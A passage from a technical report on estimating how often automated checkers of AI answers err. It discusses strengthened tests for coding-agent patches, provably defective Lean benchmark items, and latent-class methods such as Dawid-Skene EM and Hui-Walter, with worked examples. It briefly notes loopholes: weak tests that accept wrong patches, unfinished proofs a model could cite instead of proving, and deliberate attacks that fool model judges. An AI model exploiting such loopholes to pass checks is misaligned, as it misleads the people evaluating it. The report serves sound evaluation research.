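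1. GPT-5 wrote extra tests for each of the 500 tasks, aimed at the code that the reference patch affects. It also loosened any new test that demanded incidental details of that patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.
2. GPT-5 altered the reference patch to introduce a subtle fault that the original tests would miss. Three model judgments, combined by majority vote, determined whether the altered patch really behaved differently.
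3. If a wrong patch passed the expanded tests, GPT-5 wrote another test to catch it. If an equivalent patch failed, GPT-5 loosened the test responsible.
4. The researchers ran the final tests on 11,041 patches by 30 leading coding agents, all of which had passed the original tests.

One task, from the astronomy library Astropy, is to make a file reader ignore letter case. A planted wrong patch recognises "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because the existing tests tried only the first two. In another case, the model described a fault it had introduced, but its patch differed from the reference only by a missing comment. People who checked 100 of the altered patches agreed with the models 98% of the time about which were equivalent.

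The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The first draft of the extra tests caused most of the drop in the average score, lowering it by 10.3 points. Better coverage of the affected code brought the drop to 11.3 points, and tests prompted by altered patches brought it to 14.6.

The 19.8% is the share of accepted patches that the new tests reject. Unlike a mutation score, it comes from patches that agents submitted, so it does not depend on whether planted faults are realistic. Calculating *a* also requires the number of patches that failed the original tests. Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, and 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts failed. The original tests accepted the other 11,041, of which the new tests reject 2,184. If all the original failures were truly wrong and every new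 rejection is right, *a* is 2,184/(2,184 + 3,959), or about 36%.

The main uncertainty is whether the new rejections are right. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that, in 53 of them, added tests were tied to the reference patch. One such test, for the testing tool pytest, required an output of at most 42 characters because the developers had happened to choose that limit. They corrected the tests before calculating their main results, and they describe 53 out of 500 (10.6%) as a false negative rate.

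Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) object in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that this figure is the share of tasks with a problematic added test, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject. A single bad test might reject the patches of twenty agents or of none. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2% of the original 11,041 patches.

Yu and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected patches. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and the rest to smaller categories of error. This is useful for understanding what the original tests miss, but it is a weak check on the new tests because the reviewers sorted the patches by type of error and had no category for a valid patch.

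Some of the rejections are debatable. In a task from the web framework Django, 25 patches failed because they did not convert a numeric database password to text. The reference patch converts it, but the paper's summary of the task does not mention numeric passwords.

Other studies suggest how large the problem could be. The PatchDiff audit that Wu and colleagues describe compared the behaviour of 877 passing patches with that of the reference patches and found suspicious differences in 260. Reviewers examined 77 of those and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain, so anywhere from 29% to 95% of that sample could be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed extended ones were really wrong. If the same were true of the SWE-ABS rejections, about 10% of accepted patches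 would be wrong, and the original tests would still accept about 22% of wrong patches (*a*).

### Defects that a machine can prove

In formal mathematics, a computer can sometimes prove that a test item is defective. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) is the audit that Gupta and Joshi cite. It covered five Lean benchmarks, in 13 released versions with about 10,000 problems. The researchers used programs to search for statements whose formal meaning might differ from the intended one. For instance, Lean defines division by zero as zero, and subtracting 3 from 2 also gives zero if the numbers are declared as natural numbers. A formula can therefore look right but have a different meaning in Lean.

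The search produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that a person must still review to decide whether the statement is wrong, but 398 are mechanically certified. Some certificates are counterexamples, which show that the statement is false and so has no valid proof. Others show that the assumptions contradict each other, so anything follows from them and a trivial proof will pass. In 199 cases, all in a benchmark called ProverBench, the certified problem was an axiom or unfinished proof in the file, which could let a model cite a claim instead of proving it.

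A reader can confirm by hand that one of ProverBench's statements is false. The problem gives the whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)^*n*, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. Setting *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 solves the first equation, but then *x* + *u*√3 equals √3, which is not a whole-number power of 2 + √3. The error was in the original problem, which had swapped *x* and *u*, so a perfect translation into Lean would have preserved it.

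Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against reading their counts as error rates. The 13 versions overlap, with seven derived from one benchmark, and a statement can trigger several warnings. Proving that a statement is defective also doesn't establish how many verdicts the defect changed. The researchers corrected 20 unprovable statements and ran two models on the originals and the corrections. Neither model solved any of the originals, while one solved 3 of the corrected statements and the other solved 2. The 20 defects had therefore lowered each model's score by at most a few points, because most of the problems were too hard for the models anyway. Defects that make a statement too easy raise scores, and the two effects can partly cancel within one benchmark.

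### From constructed cases to a natural error rate

A single wrong verdict on a constructed case proves that the checker makes that kind of error. The percentage of wrong verdicts, however, depends on which cases someone chose to build. To estimate how often the checker errs on a model's real answers, the developer must also know how often each kind of case arises among those answers.

Software reliability has the same difficulty. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) notes that turning a count of faults into a failure rate for users requires an operational profile, meaning a description of how people actually use the software, which is notoriously hard to obtain. For a checker, the equivalent is a set of weights. If a share *w*₁ of correct answers has one form, *w*₂ has another, and so on, and the checker rejects these forms at rates *r*₁,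 *r*₂ and so on, then

*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

The same formula gives *a*, with kinds of mistake in place of forms of correct answer.

Xin's results for the default Math-Verify setting show how much the weights matter:

| Kind of rewrite | Rewrites tested | Rejected | Share of all rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces and punctuation | 15,704 | 37.2% | 93.0% |
| Sets and intervals | 634 | 37.5% | 3.8% |
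| Brackets and other delimiters | 1,067 | 18.7% | 3.2% |
| All others | 13,861 | almost none | almost none |

The matcher handles sets just as badly as punctuation. Most of the rejections involved punctuation because half of the rewrites were of that kind. The matcher rejected 20.1% of all the rewrites. If instead 5% of a model's correct answers had altered spacing or punctuation, 2% had altered brackets and 1% had altered sets, the formula would give an *r* of about 2.6%.

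The false acceptance rate in the same audit depends just as much on the mix of test cases. The three-stage matcher's tolerance grows with the size of the number, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller. Its overall rate of 16.0% is therefore the share of numbers that large in the test set. On a benchmark where 1% of the answers are that large, the matcher would accept 1% of off-by-one mistakes if those were spread evenly.

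Xin calls the measured rejection rates a lower bound on those for real outputs, but also acknowledges that real outputs do not contain the different rewrites in equal proportions. The measured rates are therefore not necessarily a lower bound. The constructed set leaves out some causes of rejection, which makes its rate too low, but it may also contain far more awkward punctuation than a model would produce, which would make its rate too high.

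A developer can often estimate the weights for correct answers with little effort. For example, a program can count how many of a model's answers end in a full stop. If correct and wrong answers are punctuated alike, the same proportion applies to the correct ones, so nobody needs to identify them. Measuring how often each kind of mistake occurs is harder, and usually requires people to read a random sample of answers.

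A checker's overall detection rate depends on how common each kind of fault is, so it can hide a kind that the checker misses entirely. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's own checker caught 91% of them overall, but it accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. This kind of fault appears to have been uncommon in ordinary runs. Among 587 unaltered runs that the checker had accepted, a separate set of rules flagged 9 (1.5%) in which the agent had rightly ordered nothing but had never looked up the laboratory result needed to justify that decision.

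Even correct weights are not enough if planted mistakes are easier to spot than natural ones of the same general kind. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compared the two by asking 12 models to review 42 hardware designs, each with a real bug written by a language model and an artificial one made by a small change to the correct code. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). The paper suggests that a swapped operator stands out, while a bug written by a model is harder to notice because the code around it was generated to look right. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of judges for clinical notes, found a similar gap. One judge scored 0.939 on errors the researchers had constructed and 0.827 on errors physicians had curated.

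A threefold gap like the one for hardware bugs can matter a lot when most answers are wrong. On the harder benchmark from earlier sections, 10% of answers are correct, the checker has *a* = 5% and *r* = 10%, and the pass rate is 13.5%. If planted mistakes gave an *a* of 1.6%, the pass-rate equation would put the share of correct answers at 13.5% instead of 10%. The developer would conclude that the checker's errors had hardly affected the score, even though a third of the accepted answers were wrong.

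Deliberate attacks give a checker's worst-case error rate, because the attacker looks for the answers most likely to fool it. Gupta and Joshi's survey shows that, for model judges, this rate can be much higher than the error rate on ordinary answers.

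## How can error rates be computed from votes alone?

Latent-class models estimate a checker's error rate on a model's real answers, which may differ from test cases with known answers. Several checkers vote on each answer, and the developer infers from the pattern of votes how often each checker is wrong and how many answers are correct. The method treats the correctness of each answer as a hidden (or "latent") fact with two possible values, so the developer doesn't need to know whether any particular answer is correct.

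The idea comes from medicine, where doctors often disagree and no test can show who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates when the patients' true condition is unknown. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery (mentioned in Walter and Irwig's 1988 review of such methods, *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*). Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, proved that two imperfect tests are enough if doctors give both to two populations with different rates of the disease.

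Both methods assume conditional independence. Real checkers often violate this assumption, and the next section describes the consequences. The calculations below show what we can learn from votes when the assumption holds.

### Counting unknowns

One checker leaves three unknowns, *q*, *a* and *r*. Each additional checker adds its own *a* and *r*, so *R* checkers have 2*R* + 1 unknowns. But each additional checker also doubles the number of possible vote patterns, from four with two checkers to eight with three. The shares of answers showing each pattern must add up to 100%, so the last share follows from the others and the data provide 2^*R* − 1 free numbers.

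| Checkers | Unknowns | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Two checkers are therefore not enough, even if their errors are independent. For example, these two situations both produce exactly the vote counts given in the section on disagreement:

| | Share correct (*q*) | First checker | Second checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 60% | *a* = 5%, *r* = 10% | *a* = 10%, *r* = 20% |
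| Alternative | 50% | *a* = 14%, *r* = 2% | *a* = 18%, *r* = 14% |

Three is the smallest number of checkers for which the votes supply as many numbers as there are unknowns. This does not always guarantee a unique solution, but here it nearly does. Four checkers supply six more numbers than there are unknowns, and Walter and Irwig suggest using the extra six to test whether the model fits the data. Three checkers supply no extra numbers, so the model can fit the votes perfectly even when its assumptions are false.

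### Solving for three checkers

Call the two checkers in the running example A and B, and add a checker C with *a* = 20% and *r* = 10%. If their errors are conditionally independent, the expected votes on 10,000 answers are:

| A | B | C | Answers | Truly correct (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | accepts | accepts | 3,892 | 3,888 |
| accepts | accepts | rejects | 448 | 432 |
| accepts | rejects | accepts | 1,008 | 972 |
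| accepts | rejects | rejects | 252 | 108 |
| rejects | accepts | accepts | 508 | 432 |
| rejects | accepts | rejects | 352 | 48 |
| rejects | rejects | accepts | 792 | 108 |
| rejects | rejects | rejects | 2,748 | 12 |

The developer sees everything except the last column. The pass rates are 0.56 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.62 for C.

The solution starts from how much more often two checkers accept the same answer than they would if their verdicts were independent. A and B both accept 43.4% of the answers. If their verdicts were independent, this would be the product of their acceptance rates, 0.56 × 0.52, or 29.1%. The difference, 0.1428, is their covariance. The covariance is also 0.1428 for A and C, and it is 0.1176 for B and C.

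The checkers agree this often because they all respond to the truth. On correct answers, A's acceptance rate is above its pass rate by (1 − *q*)*J*(A), where *J*(A) is A's acceptance gap. On wrong answers, it is below the pass rate by *qJ*(A). The same is true of B. Conditional independence allows us to multiply these differences within each group of answers, and averaging over the two groups gives

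cov(A, B) = *q*(1 − *q*)²*J*(A)*J*(B) + (1 − *q*)*q*²*J*(A)*J*(B) = *q*(1 − *q*)*J*(A)*J*(B)

The three covariances and three pass rates make six numbers. The seventh is the third central moment, *T*. To calculate it, write each verdict as 1 for accept and 0 for reject, subtract the checker's pass rate, multiply the three results for each answer, and take the average over all answers. In terms of the observed shares, this equals

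*T* = *p*(ABC) − *p*(AB)*p*(C) − *p*(AC)*p*(B) − *p*(BC)*p*(A) + 2*p*(A)*p*(B)*p*(C)

where *p*(AB), for example, is the share of answers that A and B both accept. Here *T* is −0.01999. The argument used for the covariance shows what it measures. Correct answers contribute *q*(1 − *q*)³ times the product of the three gaps, and wrong answers subtract (1 − *q*)*q*³ times the same product, so

*T* = *q*(1 − *q*)(1 − 2*q*)*J*(A)*J*(B)*J*(C)

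The rest is algebra, which Subtil and colleagues set out in medical notation:

1. Divide *T* by the square root of the product of the three covariances. If the gaps are positive they cancel, leaving *V* = (1 − 2*q*)/√[*q*(1 − *q*)]. Here *V* = −0.01999/0.04897 = −0.408.
2. Squaring *V* and rearranging gives *q*(1 − *q*) = 1/(4 + *V*²) = 0.24, so *q* is 0.6 or 0.4. Since *V* is negative, 1 − 2*q* must be negative too, and *q* is 0.6.
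3. Find each gap from the covariances. For A, *J*(A)² = cov(A, B) × cov(A, C)/[cov(B, C) × *q*(1 − *q*)] = 0.1734/0.24 = 0.7225, so *J*(A) = 0.85. For B and C, the gap is 0.70.
4. The pass-rate equation gives *a* = *p* − *qJ*, and then *r* = 1 − *a* − *J*.

| Checker | *p* | *J* | *a* = *p* − 0.6*J* | *r* = 1 − *a* − *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.85 | 5% | 10% |
| B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 10% | 20% |
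| C | 0.62 | 0.70 | 20% | 10% |

Every rate matches the value used to generate the votes.

The method fails if one checker has a gap of zero. If C voted at random, its covariances with A and B would both be zero, so step 3 would divide by zero, and the developer would have only two useful checkers.

### The mirror image

Step 1 assumed that the gaps are positive. Without that assumption, a second solution fits the same eight counts exactly:

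| | Share correct (*q*) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | 60% | *a* = 5%, *r* = 10% | *a* = 10%, *r* = 20% | *a* = 20%, *r* = 10% |
| Mirror image | 40% | *a* = 90%, *r* = 95% | *a* = 80%, *r* = 90% | *a* = 90%, *r* = 80% |

The mirror image swaps the labels "correct" and "wrong", so every gap changes sign and A's becomes −0.85. We can tell from the votes that the answers fall into two groups, one of which the checkers mostly accept, but not whether that group is the correct one.

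We only need to assume that one checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The covariances in the example are all positive, so the three gaps must have the same sign, and if one is positive, they all are. If C alone were worse than chance, its covariances with A and B would be negative, so we could detect the problem from the votes. Hui and Walter also place this condition only on the established test, and consider it reasonable for any test of practical value.

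Subtil and colleagues note that medical researchers usually choose whichever of the two values of *q* is below 50%, because most diseases are uncommon. This rule is unreliable for AI benchmarks, where a strong model may get most answers right. In the example, combining *q* = 0.4 with positive gaps would mean that A accepts 107% of correct answers.

### Three readers of chest X-rays

Walter and Irwig apply the three-source model to real data. Three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, and recorded whether each man had pleural thickening, a scarring of the lining of the lungs. None of the readers saw it in 1,513 men, all three saw it in 34, and they disagreed about the other 145.

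| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms among healthy men | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Missed cases | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Missed cases, taking the majority's view as the truth | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |

The model estimates that 5.4% of the men have thickening. The four steps above give the same estimates as the model. Treating the majority vote as the truth makes every reader look better, partly because each reader's own vote counts toward the majority. It also counts a man with thickening as healthy if two readers miss it, which happens fairly often at these rates.

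The estimated rates of missed cases are uncertain, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 90 of the men had the condition. Readers 1 and 3 agreed with each other more than either did with reader 2. Walter and Irwig point out that this could mean either that reader 2 was less accurate, as the model implies, or that readers 1 and 3 shared some mistakes. Votes from only three readers are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

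### Expectation-maximisation

The formulas above need exactly three checkers that all vote on every answer, and sampling noise can push their results outside the range from 0% to 100%. Dawid and Skene instead search for the maximum likelihood estimate, the set of rates under which the observed votes are most probable. Their method, expectation-maximisation (EM), rests on two facts. If we knew which answers were correct, we could count each checker's errors, and if we knew the error rates, we could work out how likely each answer is to be correct. EM starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

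1. Give each answer a starting probability of being correct. A simple choice is 1 if most checkers accept it and 0 otherwise.
2. Estimate *q* as the average of these probabilities, and estimate each checker's *a* and *r* by counting. An answer with a 70% probability counts as 0.7 of a correct answer and 0.3 of a wrong one.
3. Use the new rates to update each answer's probability with Bayes' rule.
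4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the three-checker example, at least two checkers accept 5,856 of the 10,000 answers, so the first estimate of *q* is 58.6%. A accepts 252 of the other 4,144 answers, so its *a* is estimated at 6.1%. It rejects 508 of the 5,856, so its *r* is estimated at 8.7%. The same method gives an *a* of 8.5% and an *r* of 17.2% for B, and an *a* of 19.1% and an *r* of 7.7% for C.

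Step 3 then revises the probability that each answer is correct. For example, A rejects 508 answers that the other two accept. The chance that an answer is correct and gets these votes is 0.586 × 0.087 × 0.828 × 0.923, or about 0.039. The chance that it is wrong and gets them is 0.414 × 0.939 × 0.085 × 0.191, or about 0.006. The probability that such an answer is correct is therefore 0.039/(0.039 + 0.006), or about 86%, down from the 100% assumed at the start. For the 252 answers that only A accepts, the probability rises from 0% to 27%.

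| Round | *q* | A's *a* | A's *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 59.1% | 6.3% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 6.0% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 59.5% | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 59.6% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| Final value | 60.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

By this point, each round closes only about a quarter of the remaining gap in *a*. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", though speed hardly matters for a calculation this small on a modern computer.

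The starting guess determines which solution EM reaches. A majority vote leads to the right one if most checkers are better than chance. Starting from the opposite labels would lead to the same solution with the labels flipped, and the output would not show that anything was wrong.

EM also produces a probability that each answer is correct. At the final values, this is 85% for an answer that only B and C accept and 43% for one that only A accepts. A majority vote would reject the second answer, but its probability is still 43% because A rarely accepts wrong answers. A developer with time to read a few hundred answers could start with the 252 that only A accepts, because they are the most uncertain.

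Dawid and Skene's model also handles ratings with more than two categories, such as degrees of fitness for surgery. According to the user's guide to Stan, a program for fitting statistical models, the model is fairly easy to extend to cases where some raters skip some items. This is useful when one checker is too expensive to run on every answer or sometimes returns no verdict.

### Adding prior ranges

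The Bayesian version combines the votes with what the developer already believes. The developer gives every unknown a prior distribution, describing how plausible each value is before anyone looks at the data. For each answer, the model multiplies the probability of its votes if the answer is correct by *q*, multiplies their probability if the answer is wrong by 1 − *q*, and adds the two products. The likelihood is the product of these sums across all answers. A computer draws thousands of sets of values in proportion to prior times likelihood, and the middle 95% of the draws for each rate form its credible interval.

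Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, provide a practical set of priors, which they used in simulations of five medical tests. In this report's terms, they were:

- *q* could be anything from 0% to 100%, with all values equally plausible.
- *a* was below 45% with 95% probability for four of the tests, and below 26% for the fifth.
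- The acceptance rate on correct answers could be anything between *a* and 100%, with all values equally plausible.

The last of these makes every gap positive, which rules out the mirror image. If all the rates could range freely from 0% to 100%, the solution and its mirror image would be equally plausible. The average of *q* over all the draws would then be 50%, halfway between 60% and 40%, regardless of the amount of data.

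Priors can also include information about particular checkers. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes software for fitting the Dawid-Skene model, gives the raters' quality and common mistakes as examples. An earlier audit could provide this information. If an audit of A had found *a* to be between 2% and 8%, a prior limited to that range would rule out the alternative in the two-checker table, where *a* is 14%.

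Priors let a developer fit a model with more unknowns than free numbers, but the votes alone do not determine the result. More answers would not narrow the choice between values that fit equally well, so the interval would always depend partly on the prior. A developer can test for this by refitting with different priors. If the estimates change a lot, much of the information is coming from the prior.

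### Two checkers and two sets of answers

Hui and Walter's method needs only two checkers, but also two sets of answers with different shares correct. Each set has four possible vote patterns whose shares sum to one, so the two sets together give six free numbers. If each checker has the same error rates in both sets, there are also six unknowns: one *q* for each set, and an *a* and an *r* for each checker.

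Suppose checkers A and B judge 10,000 answers from a strong model that is right 60% of the time and 10,000 from a weak model that is right 30% of the time:

| | A's pass rate | B's pass rate | Both accept | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 0.560 | 0.520 | 0.4340 | 0.14280 |
| Weak model | 0.305 | 0.310 | 0.2195 | 0.12495 |

Call the two shares correct *q*₁ and *q*₂, and let *D* be the difference *q*₁ − *q*₂. A's *a* is the same in both sets, so it cancels when we subtract the pass rates, leaving *J*(A)*D* = 0.255. For B, *J*(B)*D* = 0.21. The product *J*(A)*J*(B) is therefore 0.05355/*D*². Putting this into the covariance formula for each set gives

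*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) = (0.14280/0.05355)*D*² = 2.667*D*²

*q*₂(1 − *q*₂) = (0.12495/0.05355)*D*² = 2.333*D*²

Subtracting the second equation from the first and dividing by *D* gives 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ = *D*/3. This and the definition of *D* give both shares in terms of *D*, and substituting them back gives *D*² = 0.09. If *D* is 0.3, the shares are 60% and 30%, and the gaps are 0.255/0.3 = 0.85 and 0.21/0.3 = 0.70, as they should be. If *D* is −0.3, the shares are 40% and 70%, and the gaps change sign. If the two models are equally accurate, *D* is zero and there is no solution.

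Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One population came from a school district in the southern United States, and the other from a tuberculosis hospital in Missouri.

| | Both positive | Only Mantoux positive | Only Tine positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Hospital | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

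Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected. They put the false alarm rate at 0.7% for Mantoux and 1.6% for Tine, and estimated that Mantoux missed 3.4% of infections and Tine 3.1%. The hospital study also included 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proved by growing the bacteria in a laboratory. Mantoux missed 3.0% of those cases and Tine 3.3%, close to the estimates. This supports the estimated miss rates well but doesn't test the false alarm rates. Hui and Walter say that independence is a reasonable assumption for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less obviously reasonable for two skin tests.

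A simpler method worked almost as well on these data. Hui and Walter treated Mantoux as perfect, then estimated Tine's false alarm rate as 1.7% from the school district, where few people were infected, and its miss rate as 3.4% from the tuberculosis hospital, where most were. A developer with one very easy and one very hard set of problems could do the same, but few pairs of sets differ as much as these two groups did.

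The extra assumption that error rates are equal across the sets is hard to meet when one set comes from a weak model and the other from a strong one, because the two models may write in different formats and the strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Splitting one model's answers by subject or difficulty raises the same problem. Walter and Irwig give an example from breast cancer screening, where the accuracy of an X-ray may depend on a woman's age because breast tissue changes over time.

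With two checkers and two sets, no numbers are left over to test the assumption. With a third checker, a developer could use the three-checker method on each set separately and see whether the error rates match.

### Weaver

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) used these ideas to build Weaver, which combines many unreliable checkers to choose the best of several answers. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, wrote 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Up to 33 checkers, a mix of model judges and models trained to score answers, then assessed every answer.

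Weaver turns the scores into accept or reject votes and estimates each checker's error rates from its pass rate and its agreement with each of the others. It takes *q* from a small labelled sample (1% of each benchmark, or roughly five to ten questions) instead of using three-way statistics like *T*. In the three-checker example, knowing that *q* is 0.6 would let us skip the first two steps and find the gaps directly from the covariances. With 33 checkers there are 528 pairs and only 66 unknown error rates, so no set of rates fits every pair exactly, and Weaver looks for the set that minimises the total squared mismatch. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct and picks the most likely one.

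| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Perfect checker | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

The unlabelled votes contributed a great deal. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, reached only 70.5% on MATH-500 and 55.9% on GPQA Diamond when it learned to combine the checkers' scores from 1% of the labels alone. In a separate comparison, increasing the labelled share from 1% to 5% raised Weaver's average from 84.5% to 87.5%, and labelling everything brought no further gain.

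Weaver also has to rule out the mirror-image solution, because pass rates and pairwise agreement stay the same if every gap changes sign. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore assume that most checkers are better than chance and discard those that accept or reject nearly everything. On GPQA Diamond, this filtering raised the score from 52.0% to 72.7%.

These results are only indirect evidence that the estimated error rates are right. Picking the best of 100 answers requires a good ranking, which inaccurate rates can still produce. The paper also reports an average correlation of only about 0.03 between two checkers' scores and presents this as a sign of useful diversity. But good checkers should be correlated, because their scores all depend on whether the answer is correct. In the running example, the correlation between A's and B's verdicts is 0.58 even though their errors are independent.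 A correlation near zero may mean that many of the 33 checkers were not much better than chance, which would make their error rates hard to estimate.

### A direct test on classifiers

Slote and Lee (2024) compared Hui-Walter estimates with known error rates in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*. They trained two classifiers, a random forest and a support vector machine, to recognise malignant breast tumours, each from a different set of measurements to make their errors less related. They then divided 369 test cases into two groups with a clustering method that used only the tumours' measurements, and estimated all six unknowns by the Bayesian method.

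| | Estimate | 95% interval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share malignant, group 1 | 81.9% | 69.3% to 94.7% | 63.5% |
| Share malignant, group 2 | 3.5% | 0.0% to 8.4% | 12.2% |
| Random forest, false alarms | 4.4% | 0.4% to 8.1% | 3.1% |
| Random forest, missed tumours | 31.0% | 19.8% to 42.5% | 21.1% |
| Support vector machine, false alarms | 10.1% | 5.4% to 15.0% | 13.2% |
| Support vector machine, missed tumours | 45.3% | 35.7% to 54.7% | 45.1% |

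The estimated error rates were fairly close to the true values, and all four intervals contain them. The estimated shares of malignant tumours were not close, and neither interval contains the true share.

The likely reason is that the method assumes the random forest misses the same share of malignant tumours in both groups, and the published counts indicate that it did not. Group 2 contained 180 tumours, of which about 22 were malignant, but the random forest called only 10 malignant, so it missed at least 12 of the 22, or 55%. Over both groups it missed about 30 of 142 malignant tumours, so in group 1 it missed at most 18 of 120, or 15%. The clustering probably caused the difference, because a malignant tumour that resembles benign ones would tend to land in the mostly benign group and would also be harder to recognise.

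Slote and Lee's second test went worse. Two classifiers predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with women and men as the two groups. The classifiers' estimated false alarm rates were 0.8% and 1.0%, but the true rates were 5.8% and 9.4%. The method also estimated that they missed 39.2% and 20.7% of high earners, when they actually missed 55.4% and 47.7%. The sample of 6,513 people was much larger than in the tumour test, so the intervals were narrow, and none of the four contained the true rate. The interval for the first false alarm rate, for example, ended at 1.5%. The classifiers probably made many of the same mistakes, such as predicting a high income for well-educated people who earned little, and the method counted this agreement as evidence of accuracy.

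## What happens when checkers make the same mistakes?

The methods in the previous section assume that checkers agree only because they all respond to the truth. Checkers can also agree because they make the same mistakes, as the nine model judges in Kohli's study did. A latent-class model that assumes independence counts both kinds of agreement as accuracy.

Checkers A, B and C again judge 10,000 answers, of which 60% are correct. A has *a* = 5% and *r* = 10%, B has *a* = 10% and *r* = 20%, and C has *a* = 20% and *r* = 10%. This time, B accepts every wrong answer that A accepts, perhaps because both compare answers with the same faulty references. No checker's error rates change, but A and B now both accept 200 of the 4,000 wrong answers, compared with the 20 expected if their errors were independent.

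### Why shared errors look like accuracy

With shared false acceptances, the covariance of A and B has a second source:

cov(A, B) = *q*(1 − *q*)*J*(A)*J*(B) + (1 − *q*)*c*

Here *c* is the covariance of the two verdicts among wrong answers alone. The two checkers both accept 5% of wrong answers, instead of the 0.5% expected if their errors were independent, so *c* is 0.045. Multiplying *c* by 0.4, the share of answers that are wrong, gives 0.018, which raises the covariance over all answers from 0.1428 to 0.1608. C's acceptance rate on wrong answers is 0.42 below its overall pass rate, so the third moment, *T*, falls by 0.018 × 0.42, from −0.01999 to −0.02755.

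A developer doesn't know *c*, and the independence formulas leave it out. The extra covariance therefore makes A and B look more responsive to the truth than they are, and the estimated gap rises from 0.85 to 0.91 for A and from 0.70 to 0.75 for B. The table also includes a milder case, with an overlap halfway between independence and the maximum.

| | Independent errors | Halfway | B shares all of A's false acceptances |
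|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that A and B both accept | 20 | 110 | 200 |
| Estimated share correct (true value 60%) | 60.0% | 61.5% | 62.8% |
| A's estimated *a* (true value 5%) | 5.0% | 1.8% | −1.4% |
| B's estimated *a* (true value 10%) | 10.0% | 7.4% | 4.7% |
| C's estimated *r* (true value 10%) | 10.0% | 11.7% | 13.1% |

The other three error rates come out right in every column. C's estimate is wrong because C rejects 160 of the 200 wrong answers that A and B both accept. The formulas treat many of these as correct answers, so they count C's rejections of them as mistakes, even though C avoided the error that A and B shared.

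The negative error rate in the last column is impossible, so it serves as a warning, although sampling noise can also push a small rate below zero when the errors are independent. The EM algorithm would remove this warning because it keeps every rate between 0% and 100%. It would estimate A's *a* at about zero and treat every answer A accepts as certainly correct. The halfway case gives no warning, even though the estimate of A's false acceptance rate is less than half the true rate.

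Shared false rejections have the mirror-image effect. They make A's and B's *r* look too low and C's *a* too high.

### Ten ratings from one judge

Errors overlap even more when a developer asks one model judge about the same answer several times and treats each rating as if it came from a separate checker. Yichi Zhang and Ignacio Martinez of Google tested this in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, using 52,500 judgments. They drew 150 items from VerifyBench, where half of the responses are correct, and 100 from a harder set, where 24 of the 100 sampled responses were correct. Each item has a question, a reference answer, a model's response and an existing human label for whether the response agrees with the reference.

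Seven open-weight models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, rated every item ten times under each of three prompts. The first was the benchmark's own prompt, the second added a question about the item's difficulty, and the third left out the reference answer, so the model had to solve the problem itself. Seven models, three prompts and two sets of items make 42 settings. In each setting, Zhang and Martinez fitted latent-class models to the ratings without using the human labels, then compared the estimated error rates with those calculated from the labels.

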